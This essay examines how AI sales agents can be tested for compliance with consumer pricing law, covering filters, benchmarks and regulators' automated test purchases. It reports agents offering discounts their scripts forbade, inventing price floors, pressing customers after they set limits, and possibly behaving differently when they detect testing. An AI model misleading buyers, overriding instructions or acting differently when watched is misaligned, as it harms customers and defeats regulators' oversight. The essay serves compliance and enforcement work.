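Testing an AI sales agent against the legal rules is a much stronger safeguard than telling it to be accurate. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) reports tests in which AI sales agents sometimes offered discounts that were not in their product scripts, despite explicit instructions to follow them.

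A pricing system can still be wrong. If someone forgets to enter the £12 service fee, every customer will see £85. A single test purchase will find that mistake because it is the same each time, but a small test could easily miss an error that an agent makes once in 2,000 chats.

The agent can also mislead people without using digits. "About a third off" and "half what you'd pay elsewhere" are price claims, but a filter that looks only for digits will miss them. The agent could also mislabel a genuine £1,000 recommended price as the former price. To prevent this, the system should supply the whole phrase, such as "recommended retail price £1,000".

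The agents in Tannenbaum's trial were less constrained. They wrote their own messages, and a filter checked prices, discounts and policy statements against the website's data before the shopper saw them. Unauthorised offers still got through, and the trial's safety rules paused agents on two sites as a result. The data could also be up to 24 hours old, so an agent might quote an outdated price until the next update.

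Haggling needs a different arrangement, in which the agent passes each bid to the pricing system. If a buyer offers 850 for a sofa, the system accepts the bid or returns a counteroffer of 900. The agent has no access to the retailer's minimum price of 800, so it cannot reveal it. It could still invent a minimum, so the filter would have to block statements such as "I can't go any lower".

### Published benchmarks

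Several benchmarks test abilities related to following consumer law, but none can certify that an agent follows it. Qin and Zhao wrote 24 rules for sales agents, three of them about prices and fees. They tested whether models could apply a rule in a written question and then follow it in a conversation based on the same facts. The models answered 90% to 99% of the questions correctly but completed only 3% to 17% of the conversations safely.

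In one case, GPT-5 mini correctly distinguished a confirmed tuition price from possible later fees when answering the question. In the conversation, when the customer asked it to stop selling, it offered to check the list of fees again.

The gap is large partly because the conversation test is harder. An agent could follow every rule and still fail if it did not end the conversation properly, and the researchers chose cases in which a rule restricted what the agent could do. A language model identified many of the violations, and Qin and Zhao did not publish a comparison with human judgements. The rules are also invented, so breaking one is not necessarily illegal. But the results show that a retailer learns little from asking an agent whether it knows the rules.

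When Qin and Zhao told Qwen3-8B to give neutral assistance instead of pursuing a sale, the share of its conversations with a serious violation fell from 67.8% to 53.6%. Instructions to track the conversation or check each draft did not reliably make the model safer.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models harmless-looking requests that an agent could carry out legally or illegally, in six areas of EU law including consumer protection. The benchmark compares the settings an agent chooses when using a software tool with a list of unlawful choices, each backed by a citation. A similar test could check whether an agent publishing an offer turns off the display of compulsory fees. Code can score that choice without judging the agent's wording.

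The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully 55% of the time across all six areas. Adding the relevant legal text to its instructions made almost no difference. These models are now old, and the benchmark covers only an agent's first response, so it would miss a fee that appeared at the end of a long chat. The 600 requests are also variations on 60 that people wrote, so the sample is less varied than it looks. *CXBench* (2026) addresses the related problem of whether agents follow required procedures in regulated customer service.

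A simple benchmark for pricing law could give an agent an invented price history and a table of fees, then count how often the agent states a "was" price above the lowest price of the previous 30 days or quotes less than the total price.

### How regulators find breaches at scale

Regulators can find some breaches without seeing a retailer's records. The CMA's *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) describes AI agents that look for harm to consumers on a large scale. It also describes an Internet Lab that simulates purchases and captures evidence to forensic standards.

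An automated shopper is particularly well suited to testing for drip pricing. It can ask for the lamp, record the first quote of £80, continue to the payment page and record £97. Osborne Clarke's *CMA issues first fines under its new UK direct consumer enforcement powers* (2026) reports that the CMA's AI can follow purchases in this way, and that its use led to the investigations of StubHub, Marks Electrical and Euro Car Parks. But the £473,000 fine on Euro Car Parks was for failing to answer a demand for information, a failure that an automated shopper could not have discovered. The CMA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* is less specific, saying that its new AI tools helped to identify harm.

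Poland's consumer authority, UOKiK, is examining seven bookmakers with its own AI tool for finding dark patterns (Tupikova, 2026, *Poland's Consumer Watchdog Is Using AI to Hunt Dark Patterns*). Dark patterns are harder to identify than a missing fee, so UOKiK's staff will probably have to review more of the tool's findings than they would for missing fees.

False former prices take longer to detect from outside. A regulator can record a retailer's prices daily and compare them with later "was" claims, but it must start before the sale. It needs the retailer's records to discover that an agent lied about its lowest price. The CMA sent 46 formal demands for information in the first year of its new powers, according to Cochrane. Euro Car Parks ignored one, partly because some of its staff thought the CMA's messages were a scam and blocked the CMA's email addresses.

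AI sales agents may also behave differently with automated shoppers. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and a dishonest retailer could program its agent to quote full prices to any visitor that looked automated. Regulators can guard against this by comparing their test purchases with logs of real customers' chats.

A regulator that finds more breaches may not be able to prosecute them all. In the same year, the CMA opened investigations into 14 businesses and sent 157 advisory and warning letters. Letters can work well when the breach is easy to fix. After the CMA wrote to 54 publishers of online reviews, 90% took action.

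### Will agents switch to lawful pressure?

One objection to these tests is that agents will replace banned tactics with legal ones that exploit buyers just as much. Suppose an honest agent sells 30 sofas per 100 chats, one that uses a false "was" price sells 36, and one that plays on shoppers' anxieties sells 34. If the retailer penalises false prices heavily enough, training will favour playing on anxiety instead, because it still sells more sofas than honesty does, and the price checks will not detect it.

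Agents already apply pressure readily. In Qin and Zhao's study, about four in five of the conversations that did not end safely involved an agent that kept pursuing its goal after the customer had set a limit. These agents were not reacting to a ban on false discounts. If an agent already uses both tactics and sells 38 sofas, stopping the false discounts may take it back to 34 with no increase in pressure. Checking prices makes buyers worse off only if the agent responds with more pressure and the extra pressure does more harm than the false prices did.

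A substitute may also be less harmful. A check against product records would catch the invented claim in *Moloch's Bargain* that a phone case was silicone, but would probably miss the vaguer praise for its materials. If the agent switched to the vaguer praise, buyers would still be better off because they would no longer believe a specific falsehood about the product.

The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act has nearly twenty new obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Even if the European Commission gains its proposed power to ban further dark patterns, a developer can retrain an agent much faster than the Commission can use that power. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well enough from AI agents and personalised prices.

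A retailer can reduce the incentive to find substitutes by changing what it rewards. When Tannenbaum left out the training examples that taught Javo to respect shops' policies, Javo's score for selling rose only from 7.01 to 7.13 out of 10, but its success rate on retail service tasks with store policies to follow fell from 73% to 58%. This suggests that following the rules reduces sales only slightly, although the buyers were simulated and Tannenbaum has an interest in the result.

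The retailer could also count a sale only if the customer keeps the product for 30 days. If six of the 34 buyers who bought under pressure return their sofas, and one of the 30 honest sales ends in a return, training will favour honesty by 29 sales to 28. This would do little to discourage the agent from pressuring customers to buy the £15 damage plan, because most people who regretted buying it would keep it.
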